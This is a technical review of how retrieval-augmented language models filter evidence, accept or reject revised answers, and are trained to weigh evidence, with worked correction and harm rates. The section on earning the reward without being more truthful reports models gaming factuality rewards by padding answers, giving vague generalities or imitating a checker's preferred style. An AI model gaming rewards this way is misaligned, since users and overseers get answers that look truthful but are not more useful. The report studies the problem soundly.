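Researchers often test filters on irrelevant text, which is the easiest kind to remove. For example, *ReFilter* (2026) replaced a third or two thirds of the retrieved material with unrelated medical text, and its filter lost less accuracy than other methods. Passages closer to the question are harder to filter out. With Llama 2 70B, Yoran and colleagues found that random passages lowered the score on Natural Questions from 38.4 to 31.0, and the entailment filter brought it back to 38.0. Low-ranked search results lowered the score almost as much, to 31.8, but the filter recovered only about half of the loss.

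Newer models may need less protection from irrelevant text. *IRB* (2026) reports that accuracy fell sharply when a search missed the necessary documents, but models that could answer correctly without the search tended to rely on what they had learned in training. Reasoning models were less affected than others. If irrelevant passages rarely spoil a correct draft, filtering them out prevents little harm and still discards useful evidence.

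Using a stronger model as the filter may not reduce those losses. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that more capable models judged relevance more strictly and rejected more documents that people had judged relevant. A strict filter suits a system with accurate drafts, where blocking harmful changes matters more than letting every correction through.

False passages can match the question perfectly, so they call for a different test, such as judging the source. FactReasoner does this with the prior it gives each passage. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had models rate websites and kept the documents from the highest-rated ones. They tested this on 120 yes/no questions from fields prone to misinformation. One question was whether drinking water with meals harms digestion. Some lifestyle blogs claim it does, while the Mayo Clinic's site states that it causes no problems. Yao and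 colleagues report that the filter markedly improved accuracy.

The models generally judged authority better from a site's address alone than from its address and text together. In one set-up, the correlation between Llama 3 8B's ratings and a measure based on links between websites fell from 0.66 to 0.27 when the model was also given the page's text. Developers should therefore probably give a model only the address when asking it to rate a source's authority.

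But a filter for authority can't detect a good source that the reviser will misread, such as the Wikipedia passage on "Grace and Frankie".

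## Deciding whether to keep the draft or accept the revision

Almost any filter will let through an accurate passage that the model then misreads. But the program still has the draft, so it can use an acceptance rule to choose between the draft and the revision. An ideal rule would block every harmful change and allow every correction, but that would require knowing the true answer. Real rules rely on indirect signs, such as the model's confidence in each answer.

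### Comparing the model's confidence in each answer

A model writes an answer in tokens and gives each one a probability in light of the text before it. ReFeed's rule, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the *t* tokens of an answer:

score = (1/*t*) Σᵢ log P(*x*ᵢ | context, earlier tokens)

The program scores the draft with only the question as context, and the revision with the question, the draft and the retrieved documents as context. It averages each answer's score over its tokens so that a long answer doesn't lose just for being longer, then returns the answer with the higher score.

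The formula printed in the paper omits the logarithm, so it averages the probabilities. This is probably a slip, since the text calls the result a log-likelihood, but it could change which answer wins. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average probability than one whose tokens all have 0.55 (0.63 to 0.55), but a lower average log-probability (−0.84 to −0.60). This is because a single unlikely token lowers the average much more when logarithms are used.

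The next table applies the rule to the "Grace and Frankie" case, with invented probabilities and each date treated as three tokens.

| Answer | Month | Day | Year | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: March 24, 2017 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.48 |
| Revision: January 19, 2018 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.21 |

The revision scores higher, so the program returns the wrong date. The model gave "January" a lower probability than it had given "March". The revision's higher score comes from the day and the year, which have probabilities near 1 because the passage contains only one date in January and the model is copying it. Those two probabilities show that the answer matches the passage, but not that it gives the date of season 3.

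A draft written from memory gets no such help, so the comparison favours copied answers, right or wrong. In this example, comparing only the months would keep the draft. But if a false page gave a single date, the model could be nearly certain of the month too.

Yu and colleagues justify the rule with cases like "Grace and Frankie". They don't give the probabilities for that case, so we can't tell whether the rule would have kept the right date. To measure the rule's overall effect, they removed it in tests of Codex with solved examples. The score fell from 46.4 to 45.5 on Natural Questions, from 76.6 to 76.1 on TriviaQA and from 43.5 to 42.5 on HotpotQA, an average loss of 0.8 points. The rule therefore gives a useful gain for very little extra work, since the model has already written both answers. But this is a net gain, so the rule may have blocked many harmful revisions and nearly as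 many corrections.

Wu and colleagues tried a similar rule in 2024 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, the models in their study that provided token probabilities. The average probabilities were spread almost evenly over the scale for closed-book answers but heavily skewed for answers given with a document. Because the two sets of probabilities weren't directly comparable, they also tested a calibrated version of the rule.

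One way to calibrate is to rank each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way. Suppose a closed-book answer has an average probability of 0.80, which is higher than 80% of other closed-book answers. The answer given with a document has an average probability of 0.90, but half of all such answers score at least as high. The closed-book answer is therefore preferred under ranking, even though its raw probability is lower. Ranking removes the general advantage of copied text, but a false date copied from a clear sentence can still rank near the top.

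### How CounterRefine tests a revision

Huang and Deng's CounterRefine, from March 2026, doesn't use token probabilities. It keeps the draft unless the model decides to revise and the revision passes a set of fixed checks:

1. The program searches the web with the question and keeps up to five short extracts. The model drafts an answer from these alone, or answers closed-book if the extracts don't yield a valid answer.
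2. The program repeats the first search and adds one or two more that include the draft. Each search returns up to five extracts, and the program adds them to the first ones and removes duplicates.
3. The model receives the question, the draft and all the extracts. It replies with a decision (KEEP or REVISE), a short answer and one short piece of evidence. The prompt tells it to revise only if the evidence strongly supports a different or more exact answer.
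4. If the decision is KEEP or the reply is malformed, the program returns the draft. If the decision is REVISE, it checks the new answer.

One question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The model's draft answer was Collin Roesler. The second round of searches found a list of winners with Annick Bricaud for 2018, and the model changed its answer to her.

The program rejects a revision in any of these six cases:

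- It is empty, doesn't respond to the question, or differs from the draft only in form.
- The question calls for yes or no, and the revision is anything else.
- The question calls for a name, and the revision is a clause, is too long or opens with a description.
- The question calls for a date or number, and the revision contains none.
- The model has cited no evidence.
- The revision has too few words in common with the cited evidence.

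For a date or number, the last check requires only one matching year, month or figure. For a name, it requires at least one significant word, and it favours words that appear together. After accepting a revision, the program tidies it, for instance by removing a description in brackets after a name.

Most of these checks concern the form of the answer, and the two on evidence are lenient. "May 10, 2000" could pass against a sentence whose only date is "May 10, 1999", because the month matches. None of the six compares the cited evidence with the retrieved extracts, so a misquotation could also pass. In the "Grace and Frankie" case, "January 19, 2018" would pass every check. The model still has to determine whether the evidence answers the question, and the harmful changes that Huang and Deng describe mostly come from mistakes at this step.

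### Deriving the correction and harm rates

Huang and Deng tested CounterRefine on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7%. CounterRefine changed about 242 answers (5.6%), correcting 180 wrong ones and making 8 right ones wrong. The other 54 or so changes didn't affect the score, for example because one wrong answer replaced another.

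Of the drafts, 63.7% were right, which is about 2,756, and the remaining 1,570 were wrong. The two rates are therefore

*c* = 180 / 1,570 = 11.5%  and  *h* = 8 / 2,756 = 0.3%

Huang and Deng emphasize that corrections outnumbered harmful changes by 22.5 to 1. That ratio depends on how accurate the drafts were. If 90% of the drafts had been right, and revision had still corrected the same share of wrong drafts and harmed the same share of right ones, the ratio would have been only about 4 to 1.

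Eight is also a small count, so the true harm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.6%. Even at 0.6%, revision would fix more drafts than it spoiled as long as fewer than about 95% of them were already right. The correction rate is the weaker result, because nearly nine in ten wrong drafts stayed wrong. The published totals don't show how many of these failures happened because the searches found nothing useful and how many because the model or the checks were too cautious.

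With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.1%. Huang and Deng don't report corrections and harmful changes separately, so the gain gives only a lower limit on corrections. The 5.8-point gain is about 251 questions. About 1,415 drafts were wrong, so the system must have corrected at least about 18% of them.

The GPT-5 figures need some caution because the drafts have an F1 of 58.6, well below their 67.3% accuracy. SimpleQA's official F1 score combines accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so it can't be lower than accuracy. The Claude figures fit this definition, but at least one of the two GPT-5 numbers must be wrong or measure something else. Huang and Deng attribute the unusually large rise in F1 to the wording of the answers, but that wouldn't explain an F1 below accuracy.

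### Which parts of CounterRefine matter

Huang and Deng also tested the system with parts removed on 300 HotpotQA questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Full system | 76.0 | 71.7 |
| No checks on revisions | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| No tidying of accepted revisions | 75.0 | 71.7 |
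| Simple reconsideration | 74.7 | 72.0 |

In simple reconsideration, the model reviews its answer without the guarded KEEP or REVISE step, using as many extra calls as the full system. With Claude, this method got four fewer questions right out of 300 than the full system, and with GPT-5 it got one more. Differences this small could easily be chance.

The checks may still be useful. The HotpotQA questions came with their own paragraphs, so the second search could add little that might mislead the model. The open web contains much more misleading material. But the SimpleQA test had no version without checks, so we don't know how many harmful changes the checks prevented there. The prompt's cautious wording may have prevented most harmful changes.

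Huang and Deng acknowledge that they ran each configuration only once and didn't compare CounterRefine with RARR, CRITIC or other systems that check and edit answers. Their main result shows that CounterRefine beats a single round of retrieval with the same model, but it uses one more model call and two or three more searches per question. They haven't tested whether a smaller, cheaper model could make the KEEP or REVISE decision.

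### Accepting a revision only if its support rises

Another kind of rule scores how well the evidence supports each answer. FactCorrector does this for long answers, keeping a revision only if it raises the share of supported claims. *CLIMB* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to questions about pictures, such as one about the history of a building in a photograph.

CLIMB selects five passages that are relevant but don't repeat each other, and the model answers from the best three. The model then rates the answer on whether the passages cover its claims, whether they agree with each other and the picture, and whether the answer is specific enough to verify. The average of these ratings is a confidence score between 0 and 1. Next, the model names up to two missing facts, the program reranks the five passages using those facts, and the model writes a new answer. The program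 accepts the new answer only if the confidence score rises, and stops otherwise. It also stops after three rounds or when the score reaches a set target.

The table shows how often answers were right at each level of confidence on InfoSeek, one of the two benchmarks.

| Confidence score | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 32.1% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 34.3% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 38.7% |
| 0.90 or more | 40.2% |

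Gao, Xu and colleagues call this a useful signal for ranking answers, though not a true probability. But the signal is weak, because most answers that scored 0.80 or more were wrong. Accuracy on the whole benchmark was 39.1%, so at least four in five answers must have scored that high.

The table also compares answers to different questions, while the rule is used to choose between two answers to the same question. A misread date could score well on all three ratings, because it is specific and appears in the passages. Removing the repeated rounds lowered accuracy on InfoSeek from 39.1% to 33.0%, but Gao, Xu and colleagues didn't test the rounds without the acceptance rule, so the gain may come mostly from looking at the passages again.

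### Always following the document

Some methods settle conflicts in the document's favour. They change how the model writes an answer rather than choosing between two finished ones. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, run the model twice for every token, once with the document and once without. Each run gives every possible next token a raw score, before the model turns these scores into probabilities. The program combines the two:

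final score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

Suppose that, with the document, "2017" scores 2.0 and "2018" scores 1.8, while from memory they score 3.0 and 0.5. The model would normally write "2017". With α = 1, the method doubles each score obtained with the document and subtracts the score from memory. This gives 1.0 for "2017" and 3.1 for "2018", so the model writes "2018" instead.

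The simplest method of this kind uses one fixed value of α for every token. FIDES sets α separately for each token, using higher values where the two runs differ more in their predictions and internal activity. This concentrates the effect on names, dates and other words that give the answer.

The main tests of FIDES give the model a passage containing a plausible false answer to a question about which it already has strong knowledge, and they count giving the false answer as success. With Llama 3 8B on altered Natural Questions passages, FIDES raised the success rate from 70.2% to 88.2%. In a revision system, most of these successes would count as harm. Yu, Xing and colleagues say that FIDES can follow wrong evidence and doesn't check whether a document is true. But it resists irrelevant documents fairly well. When half the documents were random, its accuracy on ordinary PopQA questions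 fell by 5.7 points, compared with 12.8 points for the model's usual way of generating text.

*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) addresses the opposite problem to the "Grace and Frankie" example. Asked when Britain's right-to-buy housing scheme began, a model answered 1979 from memory, although the passage it was given had the correct year, 1980. CoRect finds the layers of the network where stored knowledge suppresses a word that the document supports, and cancels that effect.

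Ma, Zhang and Nie tested it with both real and altered passages, so we can estimate the policy's gains and risks. The middle columns give the percentage of answers that match the passage's answer, first without CoRect and then with it.

| Model | Real passages | Altered passages | True passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.7 → 71.2 | 60.7 → 79.3 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.5 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 80.2 | 75% |
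| Mistral 7B | 46.3 → 56.3 | 44.5 → 70.4 | 72% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.2 → 49.0 | 49.3 → 76.5 | 85% |

We calculated the last column, which shows the share of passages that must be true for CoRect to raise accuracy. For Llama 3, true passages raise accuracy by 2.5 points and false ones raise the rate of false answers by 18.7 points, so the share must exceed 18.7 / (18.7 + 2.5), or 88%. This assumes that every additional false answer replaces a right one. Some probably replace other wrong answers, so the real requirement is somewhat lower.

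Even with sound passages, CoRect may not help a stronger model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, tested it as a competitor to their own method on six ordinary question sets. With Qwen3-8B, the average F1 score was 61.0, compared with 75.1 for plain retrieval. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, CoRect scored 60.8 and plain retrieval 56.0. (The paper's text says that CoRect did worse on the small model too, which contradicts its own table.)

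### When each policy is right

The break-even arithmetic gives a simple result for a system that always takes the document's answer. Let *p* be the share of questions for which the document is right, and suppose this doesn't depend on whether the draft is right. The correction rate is then *p* and the harm rate is 1 − *p*, so the change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*p* − *a*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *a*

where *a* is the share of drafts that are right. Following the document pays when documents are right more often than drafts. The table compares this policy with always keeping the draft, and with a perfect acceptance rule that picks the right answer whenever either source has it.

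| Drafts right | Documents right | Always keep the draft | Always follow the document | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 70% | 85% | 95.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% | 85% | 98.5% |

Simply following the document gains 15 points when drafts are weak but loses 5 when they are strong, so a system with strong drafts needs some way to tell good revisions from bad ones. The last column is an upper limit, and real rules will fall well short of it. In practice, the draft and the document also tend to fail on the same obscure questions, which leaves less for any rule to gain.

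Whether to favor the document over the draft also depends on the question. If someone asks what notice period a contract sets, the contract's answer is right by definition, and what the model remembers about typical contracts is irrelevant. The same applies to a company's current refund policy. Documents should also take priority for events after the model's training ended, provided that the pages are current. Pages retrieved from the open web to answer a question about a historical date have no such authority, so CounterRefine's preference for the draft makes more sense there.

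### Showing both answers or declining to answer

A system doesn't have to choose between the draft and the document. In the first row of the table, drafts are right 70% of the time and documents 85%. If two wrong answers always differ, the draft and the document disagree on 40.5% of questions. On those questions, the document is right 63% of the time, the draft 26%, and neither 11%.

In these cases, the document's answer is wrong 37% of the time. Whether abstaining is better depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*w*, abstaining is better when *w* is more than 0.63 / 0.37, or about 1.7. A wrong drug dose is surely that harmful, but a wrong release date may not be. Abstaining on every disagreement would leave two questions in five unanswered, including all those where the document would have corrected the draft. Setiawan's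 small models lost answers in a similar way when they had to abstain whenever the new answer differed from a confident closed-book one.

Showing both answers would include the right one in 89% of these disagreements, but the user would have to choose between them. Choosing is easy when the system also shows the sentence that led to the revision. A person who sees "March 24, 2017", "January 19, 2018" and the list of seasons can match the dates to the seasons in a few seconds. Choosing is much harder when the sources disagree, and impossible when the answer goes straight into another program.

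Two answers also take longer to read, and an unnecessary alternative can make a correct draft look doubtful. A developer could therefore show both only when they disagree, the draft was confident, and the revision passed its checks. CounterRefine has no option to show both. If the model proposes a revision and the checks reject it, the user sees only the draft and never learns that the system found a reason to doubt it.

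## Training models to weigh evidence

Filters and acceptance rules limit the damage when a model misreads a passage, but they don't change the model. A developer who can retrain the model can instead try to make it read evidence better. The training needs examples or a scoring rule to show which behaviour is good, and the model learns any mistakes they contain.

### Mixing useful and irrelevant passages

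Yoran and colleagues, whose entailment filter threw out many useful passages, also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. They took questions with known answers and put a passage before each question. The passage was equally likely to be the top Google result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. The target was always the right answer, so the model had to learn to use helpful passages and ignore the others.

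Training on 1,000 examples was enough for Natural Questions. Multi-step questions also need the right intermediate questions and answers, so a GPT-3 model wrote these without retrieval, and a program kept only those that passed a check. About 900 questions from two datasets produced about 3,100 training examples. Training Llama 2 13B on one dataset took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

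The table compares three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Questions | Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| | Low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| | Random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| | Low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
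| | Random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | Top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| | Low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| | Random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

When given random passages, the model trained on the mixture scored 3.2 points higher on average than one trained on top results alone. It came within 0.6 points of a model trained and tested without passages, so random text did almost no harm. With good passages, its only loss was 0.6 points on Natural Questions, about the normal variation between training runs and far less than the loss from the entailment filter.

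With low-ranked results, however, the mixture gained only 0.4 points over training on top results. Low-ranked results are more like the passages that mislead a real system. The experiment shows that a model can learn to ignore a passage about something else, but it is little evidence that a model can learn to handle a passage that gives the right town's founding date in the wrong sense of "founding".

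The benefit of fine-tuning also carried over only partly to new kinds of question. Yoran and colleagues trained a version on the two multi-step datasets and tested it on Bamboogle, which has 120 other multi-step questions. It scored 43.6 with random passages, compared with 39.5 for the best prompt without fine-tuning, but with top results it scored 64.7, below the best prompt's 68.9.

### Judging each document before answering

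Feng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering Through Backtracking Correction*, train a model to write a short judgement of every document before it answers. In one example, the question is who wrote "Fruits". The search returns pages on Natsuki Takaya, who drew the manga "Fruits Basket", on Charles Mason Hovey, who wrote "The Fruits of America", and on the picture book "Fruits: A Caribbean Counting Poem" by Valerie Bloom. A model trained to score each page separately scored Hovey's page 2.41 and Bloom's 2.37, so it answered Hovey. A model trained to imitate complete written judgements called all three pages relevant and answered Takaya. The model trained by Backtracking Correction rejected the pages on Takaya and Hovey and answered Bloom.

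The difficulty with imitating complete judgements is that an early mistake affects everything the model writes after it. Backtracking Correction therefore starts at the end, where there is least left to get wrong:

1. The model first learns the format from a small set of written judgements. Llama 3 8B wrote these after being told which documents were relevant.
2. The program supplies correct judgements of the first four documents. The model judges the fifth and answers the question.
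3. When a judgement is wrong, the program gives the model the true label and has it rewrite its reasoning.
4. The model trains on the pair, learning to prefer the rewritten version to the faulty one.
5. The program then supplies one correct judgement fewer, so that the model has to judge the last two documents itself. It keeps moving back in this way towards the first document.

Let *o* be the faulty reasoning and *o*⁺ the rewritten version. The training minimizes

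loss = −log σ(β log [P(*o*⁺) / P₀(*o*⁺)] − β log [P(*o*) / P₀(*o*)])

P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under a reference copy, β sets the scale, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the rewritten version becomes more likely and the faulty one less likely, relative to the copy. Direct preference optimization, which Ma and colleagues used to train models against yielding to pressure, uses the same formula. Here the model writes both versions itself, so nobody has to collect the pairs.

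The table below shows the percentage of replies that contain the right answer. The first three columns of figures are for Llama 2 7B, trained in different ways on the same data. The last is for Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model of similar size, used with ordinary retrieval.

| Questions | Scores each document separately | Imitates complete judgements | Backtracking Correction | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
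| PopQA | 52.9 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.8 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 37.1 | 43.4 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| SQuAD | 41.7 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 42.0 |

Backtracking Correction beat imitation by 2.2 to 4.2 points, and it ran more than three times as fast as scoring documents separately. But Mistral did better on three of the four datasets without this training. On WebQuestions, even the chat version of Llama 2 scored 48.6 with no documents. The comparison is a little unfair because Feng and colleagues started from a model without general chat training. Still, a developer choosing a method would want to know whether it helps a model that has had such training.

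The labels limit what the model can learn. They record whether a document is relevant, so a page on the right subject counts as good even if it is false. They also cover only the model's verdict, so correct verdicts with bad reasons can stay in the training data, as they can in DeepVerifier's. In the "Fruits" example, the model rejected the manga page because the page didn't clarify which work the question meant, but the right page doesn't clarify that either.

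### Rewards from checking answers against web pages

Labelled documents and known answers are scarce for the open-ended questions people ask chatbots, but reinforcement learning can work without them. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The program can score an answer by comparing it with retrieved pages.

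Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, train a model with a binary reward. Before training, they collected real user prompts and saved up to ten web pages for each. For every answer, a word-matching search picks the eight most relevant extracts from those pages, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer at once. The answer earns 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The trained model sees no pages, either in training or in use, so the method improves closed-book answers, which would be the drafts in a revision system.

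The program turns rewards into a training signal by comparing answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. A separate penalty grows as the model's behaviour moves away from the original model's.

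The share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over two test sets. A different model checked the claims in this test, and each claim needed supporting evidence, not just the absence of a contradiction. This makes it unlikely that Qwen3-8B had merely switched to made-up claims that no web page mentions.

For short questions, the model was allowed to say that it didn't know. The table shows the results on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, as percentages of all questions. Some of the figures are calculated from the published rates.

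| Questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| | After | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA | Before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| | After | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers, but also slightly fewer right ones. It had become better at judging when to answer but hadn't learned new facts, since its accuracy barely changed when it had to answer every question (from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA). The tradeoff is still worthwhile in most uses. On PopQA, right answers fell by 2.4 points and wrong ones by 44.4, a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about a twentieth as much harm as a right one does good. On GPQA, the threshold is about a fifth.

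Abstaining also suits a revision system, because a search prompted by "I don't know" can't spoil a right draft.

### Earning the reward without being more truthful

A model earns the full reward for saying "I don't know", the same as for a right answer. If it assigns an answer a 90% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.9 for answering and 1 for abstaining. The reward alone would therefore teach the model to abstain whenever that chance was less than 100%. The model keeps answering because training also penalizes it for moving away from the original model, which seldom abstained.

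That penalty has to be strong enough. When Chen and colleagues tested a penalty a third as strong as the one that worked, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. These contained few errors, but a judge of general quality preferred them less often.

Saying less can also be a real improvement, though. After the main training run, the average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, almost entirely because the model made about 16 fewer false claims. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

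Rewards that give partial credit can lead models to other shortcuts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from Meta, trained models partly by reinforcement learning on a score based on VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and measures how many the evidence supports. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on such a score to compare it with their own all-or-nothing reward. The rate of false claims in long answers fell to 40.6%, nearly as far as with their reward, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward.

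The model had learned to raise the share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements or replacing details with indisputable generalities, neither of which removes an error. Under the all-or-nothing reward, padding doesn't help, because an answer with one detected error scores 0 however many true statements it contains. Generalities can still earn the reward.

This comparison tests one kind of score rather than Meta's whole method, which also trained the model on fixed examples before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also tried a 0 to 10 rating for accuracy, and the model learned to write in the style the checker scored higher.

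### Training a model to retract or correct its own claims

Checking every answer with a large model and web searches is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of that work with probes, small classifiers that take as input a model's internal activity while it processes text. The premise is that this activity often reflects uncertainty about a claim even when the model states it without qualification.

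The evidence enters only once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims in long answers as supported or not, and also labelled attempts to repair the false ones. The probes learned to predict these labels from the activity of Gemma 3 12B. After that, training ran as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. When a claim looks false, the program asks the model whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and the model writes a suitable passage.
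3. Another probe estimates whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings for readable and relevant writing, which the original Gemma supplies.

The reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of Gemma rather than of the model in training, so the model can't earn a reward just by changing its own internal activity. It could still learn to write text that fools the probes. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this but say that longer training might produce it.

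In the main result, the trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. Ten points of this come from the trained model making fewer errors to begin with, and 13 come from the repairs. The remaining 35 come from leaving the repairs in the text, because the model makes fewer errors later when its earlier corrections are in view. The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 possible repairs each time and using the probes to pick the best. With the same monitoring and with repairs left in the text, the original Gemma made roughly 31% fewer false claims than it did without them, so much of the benefit doesn't need reinforcement learning.

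The trained model corrected or retracted only about a third of its false claims. Of every 100, the probes caught 56, of which the model corrected about 12, retracted 20 and mishandled 24. At the measured precision of 85%, the probes would also have flagged about 10 true claims. The 13 points are a net figure, so they don't show how many of those true claims the model then spoiled.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model was just making fewer claims. Without repairs in the text, it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. With repairs it made 59.1, a 7% drop that is far too small to explain the result. A bigger worry is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, using the same tools. If a bad page misled Gemini, the model could learn the error and the test would count it as correct. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels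 by hand, which reduces this risk.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search throughout.

### Training on a model's own revisions

The model's own attempts to improve its answers provide training data that is even easier to obtain. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had models solve logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each model then criticized and revised its own solution for up to four rounds. When its verdict changed from "incorrect" to "correct", the researchers treated the later solution as better and trained the model to prefer it. They used no reference answers or outside evidence.

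Of 100 Gemma 3 4B solutions checked before and after one revision, 27 went from wrong to right, 12 went from right to wrong, 47 stayed right, and 14 stayed wrong. The correction rate is therefore 66% (27 of the 41 initially wrong solutions), and the harm rate is 20% (12 of the 59 initially right ones). If the model approved all these revisions, 12 of the 39 pairs of original and revised solutions in which correctness changed would train it to prefer a wrong solution to a right one.

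Qi and colleagues give no counts for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, but say that harmful changes were nearly as common as corrections. That implies a very high harm rate. The model solved only 21% of test puzzles of the same size. If its drafts here were about as accurate, almost four times as many were wrong as right, so a right draft was nearly four times as likely to be made wrong as a wrong draft was to be corrected.

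The table shows percent accuracy on new puzzles. The last column gives the accuracy when the same kind of training uses true answers to determine which solution is better.

| Model | Before training | Trained on its own revisions | Trained with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

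The 1B model learned nothing from its revisions, while the 12B model learned almost as much from its revisions as from true answers. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Qwen's 7B model closed much less of the gap than Gemma's 4B. The quality of the critic seems to matter more. On a balanced sample of 100 solutions, the 1B model accepted only 16 of the 50 correct ones and the 4B model accepted 26.

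These puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, whereas a factual question may require information the model doesn't have. Retrieved evidence could supply that information and make the pairs more reliable, but it could also create convincing wrong pairs. Qi and colleagues' experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

### When the evidence behind the training is wrong

A bad revision spoils only one answer, but a bad reward changes the model that writes the drafts. Suppose a checker mixes up the seasons and dates in the "Grace and Frankie" passage while scoring eight answers. The six that give the right date, March 24, 2017, earn 0. The one that gives January 19, 2018 and the one that says the model doesn't know each earn 1. By the formula above, training then pushes the model away from the right date and towards the wrong one or an abstention, even though the passage is accurate.

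If the model learns the wrong date, it will give that date even without a retrieved document. Revision safeguards may then preserve the error, since a rule like CounterRefine's keeps the draft answer unless strong evidence contradicts it. Correcting the web page afterwards has no effect until someone retrains the model.

This danger follows from how the rewards work, but its size is unknown. Chen and colleagues assume that their documents are reliable, and their results don't show what false ones would do. A single bad page among thousands of prompts may have little effect, especially if training penalizes the model for moving away from its original version. A repeated fault is more worrying. For example, if a checker often misreads lists of dates, the model could learn to avoid giving dates at all.

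How Chen and colleagues collected their pages could produce such a pattern. They searched with an existing answer to each prompt, apparently the one an OpenAI model had given to the original user. As with drafts, a search that includes a wrong answer can bring up pages that repeat it. The program saves the pages before training begins, so it judges every later attempt at the prompt against the same ones.

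Developers can discard doubtful questions in training, which they can't do in a live system. Chen and colleagues drop prompts with fewer than three pages. Qi and colleagues, in their simpler method without revisions, ask the critic for 16 verdicts on each solution and discard the solution if fewer than 60% agree. Stricter thresholds made the verdicts more accurate but left fewer examples. Repeated votes can remove occasional misreadings, but if the page is false, a careful checker will reach the same wrong verdict every time.

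## Testing whether a revision step helps or harms

Correction and harm rates depend on the model, the questions and the search system, so a developer has to measure them on the system in question. A basic test has six steps:

1. Collect questions like those that users will ask, each with a reliable reference answer. Don't reuse questions that helped to tune the prompts.
2. Generate one draft per question and save it.
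3. Run the revision step on each saved draft and save the result.
4. Grade drafts and revisions against the reference answers, giving identical answers the same grade.
5. Count the four outcomes and calculate the correction rate and the harm rate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the controls below, starting from the same saved drafts.

The net gain alone can hide a lot of harm. Suppose 800 of 1,000 drafts are right. One system corrects 45 answers and spoils 5, while another corrects 120 and spoils 80. Both gain 4 points, but their harm rates (the share of right drafts they spoil) are 0.6% and 10%. If a better model raised the share of right drafts to 95% and each system's correction and harm rates stayed the same, the first system would still gain 0.5 points and the second would lose 6.5.

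### Separating the evidence from the second attempt

Models change some answers merely because they are prompted again. In tests by Huang and Zhang, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers to long arithmetic problems even though nobody had disputed them. A test of a revision step therefore needs a plain retry for comparison, in which the model revises its draft without any new information.

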